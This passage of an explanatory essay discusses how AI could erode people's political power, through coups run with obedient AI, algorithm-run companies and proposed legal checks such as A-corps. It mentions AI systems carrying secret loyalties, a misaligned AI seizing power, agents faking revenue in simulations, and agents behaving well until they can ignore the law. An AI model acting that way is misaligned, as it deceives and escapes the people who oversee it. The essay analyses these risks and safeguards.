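Oil seems to help autocrats stay in power more than it destroys established democracies. Norway was a democracy long before it found large oilfields in 1969, and it still is. But Norway continued to tax its citizens and need their work, so its example does not show what would happen if a state needed neither their taxes nor their work.

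The Gulf states are an imperfect fit for the comparison. Citizens are only about a tenth of Qatar's population, and foreigners do most of the work. The citizens have little political power but receive generous benefits, while the foreign workers the economy depends on have far fewer rights. If AI did the work instead, Qatar's rulers would still have whatever reasons they now have to look after citizens. The comparison therefore supports the worry that people would lose political influence more than the worry that they would starve.

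### Votes, shares and subsidies

One objection is that people have power as owners and voters, not only as workers. Shareholders own companies whether or not they work there, and voters can tax AI companies and share out the money. If AI replaced every worker tomorrow, the money now spent on wages would go first to the owners of companies, chips and land, who are also people. This would be terrible for anyone who owned nothing, but people as a whole would lose control only if the owners later lost it too.

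Kulveit and colleagues reply that owners can fall behind when an economy changes quickly. They cite Beren Millidge's example of the English landed aristocracy, who began the industrial revolution in a strong position and lost power to entrepreneurs. Since those entrepreneurs were also human, the example shows that today's owners may lose power, but it doesn't show that AI systems will take their place.

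Their reply about redistribution is stronger. If most people lived on payments from the state, they would depend on its goodwill while it no longer needed their taxes. People could still vote, but politicians might rely on AI systems to draft laws and interpret existing ones, and police might use AI to stop protests before they started. Governments could require a human to approve important decisions. Kulveit and colleagues think such rules would mostly delay the problem, because firms and countries could gain more by evading them as AI improved.

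Another objection is that this is just the familiar problem of losing control of AI. On this view, people keep control as long as AI staff do what people want, and if the staff don't, their developers trained them badly. But an AI system can do what its user wants while weakening everyone else's position. A company's lobbyist already does this, and an obedient AI lobbyist could do it more cheaply. Training AI systems to obey would not settle whom they should obey, or what should happen when their users' interests conflict.

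### Soldiers who refuse

*AI-enabled coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues more narrowly that leaders with an obedient AI workforce would no longer need other people's help to seize power. Until now, anyone attempting this has needed help from many people, any of whom could refuse or warn others. The paper describes three ways AI could remove that need: leaders could openly make AI systems loyal to themselves, someone could build in a secret loyalty that testers miss, or a few people could keep the most powerful systems for their own use.

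On 3 December 2024 the South Korean president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. The special forces commander later testified that Yoon had ordered him to drag lawmakers out and that he had not carried out the order. Yoon denied giving it. Within hours of the declaration, 190 lawmakers voted to end martial law. The Constitutional Court gave part of the credit for that vote to soldiers and police who had carried out their orders half-heartedly.

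One person's refusal does not always stop an organization. In 1989 the Chinese general Xu Qinxian would not lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing. The army replaced him, sent his troops in under other officers, and later imprisoned him. The *Challenger* launch also went ahead after the engineer refused to approve it.

The more people a coup needs, the more likely it is that someone will stop it by refusing. Suppose each person has a 5 percent chance of refusing in a way that stops the coup, and they all decide independently. The chance that everyone goes along is about 60 percent if the coup needs ten people, but less than 1 percent if it needs 100. Real soldiers watch one another, so their decisions are not independent, but copies of one AI model would probably be much more alike. The plotter may get a whole army of obedient soldiers if the model is obedient, but gets none if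 it reliably refuses.

Developers could therefore try to make AI staff a better check on firms and states than human staff are. In *Law-Following AI* (2025), Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues propose that developers design agents to refuse illegal orders. Davidson and colleagues also want developers to forbid their systems from helping with coups and to let outsiders check those systems for secret loyalties.

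But the person most able to stage a coup might also control the AI's training, and a software update could change an AI's values in a way that no president can change a general's conscience. Leaders can also change the law or claim emergency powers. In Seoul, the orders came with a martial law decree, so an AI soldier that accepted the government's word on what was lawful would have been little help. An AI that judged the law for itself would be a better check on a president but might also disobey an elected government that was in the right.

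Handing an army to AI would be risky even for someone plotting a coup. A commenter on *AI-enabled coups* points out that the plotter would have to trust the AI, without enough people to keep it under control. A misaligned system could then take power for itself.

### Who can the law punish?

The threat of prison can restrain a company only if it has a human manager to imprison. In *Self-Driving Corporations?* (2020), Armour and Eidenmüller consider companies without one. They expect algorithms to run narrow subsidiaries first, such as a company that owns one driverless taxi and handles its bookings and bills.

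Suppose a business owns 500 taxis worth $40,000 each and puts each in a separate company. One taxi causes a crash with $5 million in damage. Without insurance, limited liability may leave the victims with a claim on only that taxi, while the other 499 keep operating. Businesses can already divide themselves up this way, but a human manager who takes reckless risks might be personally liable, and that deterrent disappears when an algorithm runs the company.

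Armour and Eidenmüller propose two main safeguards. Founders would have to declare that the algorithm's goals fell within a permitted range, and the state would close the company if the goals later moved outside that range. The company would also be liable for any damage its algorithm caused unlawfully, even if nobody had been careless, and would have to be insured. If a taxi has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a $5 million crash each year, insurance costs at least $500 a year. Halving the risk would save $250, so the owner has a reason to do so even if no manager fears a lawsuit. Alternatively, shareholders could pay for injuries in proportion to their stakes, but owners can hide behind chains of foreign companies.

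The first safeguard assumes that algorithms pursue whatever goal people give them, precisely and thoroughly. That was reasonable for many business algorithms in 2020, but it does not fit the agents in the coffee and vending simulations well. A founder could truthfully declare a harmless goal and still get an agent that faked its revenue. Insurance would work better because it requires only an estimate of how often the agent causes harm, not knowledge of its goals.

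Companies might also register wherever the rules are weakest. Armour and Eidenmüller note that the Cayman Islands do not require any director to be human. Delaware requires human directors, though on one reading of its law a company can have no board.

### Giving an AI something to lose

Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, would let the law punish AI agents more directly. Fining the owner is not enough, they argue, because the owner often cannot predict or watch everything the agent does, which is also why courts punish a violent shop worker as well as, or instead of, the shop. Punishing an agent first requires working out which agent did what. This is difficult because an agent may create dozens of copies, hire other models for part of a job, and shut them all down before anyone complains.

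One proposal is the "A-corp", a company that people own and AI agents run. It could hold property, make contracts and face lawsuits in its own name. The agent in charge would hold a secure digital key and could give other agents limited permissions, such as to spend up to $100. Other businesses would refuse to deal with an agent that had no A-corp behind it. After a crime, investigators could trace the permissions back to the company and its owners, and a court could take the company's assets.

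This would deter an agent only if it had a use for those assets. Arbel and colleagues argue that any agent does, because it needs money to pursue its goals and computing power to run. Instrumental convergence, usually given as a reason to fear AI, here gives the law a way to deter it, because an agent that wants resources has something to lose. They also expect selection of the kind Alchian described. An A-corp whose chief agent gave its key to agents with other goals would waste its money and eventually close, so the survivors would behave more like single agents with stable goals.

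A court cannot take more from an A-corp, or any other firm, than it has, so the threat of losing assets works only on A-corps with substantial wealth. But a wealthy one can also afford better lawyers and lobbyists, and it may not mind losing assets tomorrow if it cares only about finishing today's task. Owners could also weaken the threat by taking the profits out as dividends.

Arbel and colleagues consider the worry that an agent might behave well until it was strong enough to ignore the law. They answer that an agent with a lawful way to get richer has less reason to rebel, and that other A-corps would want to protect the legal system they profit from. The second answer relies on a form of balancing, which has often failed among states. Arbel and colleagues also accept that A-corps might come to control much of the economy, but say that people could still tax them, limit their size and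 vote to ban them from some industries. Kulveit and colleagues expect those political powers to weaken.

The legal scholar Lynn LoPucki has argued that companies run by algorithms should be banned because they would mostly be useful to criminals. No country has adopted A-corps, although Wyoming and Tennessee recognise some organisations that software helps to govern.

### How much have people handed over?

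Firms have so far given AI a lot of work but less authority. OpenAI's users give its agents long tasks but often step in, and a manager who assigns an agent a day's programming can usually still reject the result.

A few organisations have given AI a formal role in decisions. In 2025, Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund gave an AI system a vote on its board, and Albania named another, Diella, minister responsible for government contracts. A vote or a title may mean little if people make the real decisions.

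People can also keep their titles while a machine makes most of the decisions. In 2024 the magazine *+972*, citing Israeli intelligence officers, reported that the Israeli army had used an AI system to mark suspected militants in Gaza for bombing, and that officers sometimes spent only about 20 seconds checking each one. The army denied that AI identified its targets and said that analysts examined each one independently.

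Australia's Robodebt scheme showed what can go wrong when a government removes officials from a decision, even without AI. From 2015, the government used a simple program to look for people who had claimed too much in benefits. The program spread each person's yearly income evenly over 26 fortnights. Someone who earned A$26,000 in six months and was unemployed for the other six therefore appeared to have earned A$1,000 a fortnight while claiming benefits. Officials had previously investigated such apparent overpayments, but under Robodebt the government sent demands automatically and left people to prove that they owed nothing. It unlawfully claimed more than A$1.7 billion from about 433,000 people. The government stopped using this method in 2019 after a legal challenge and later agreed to repay the money.
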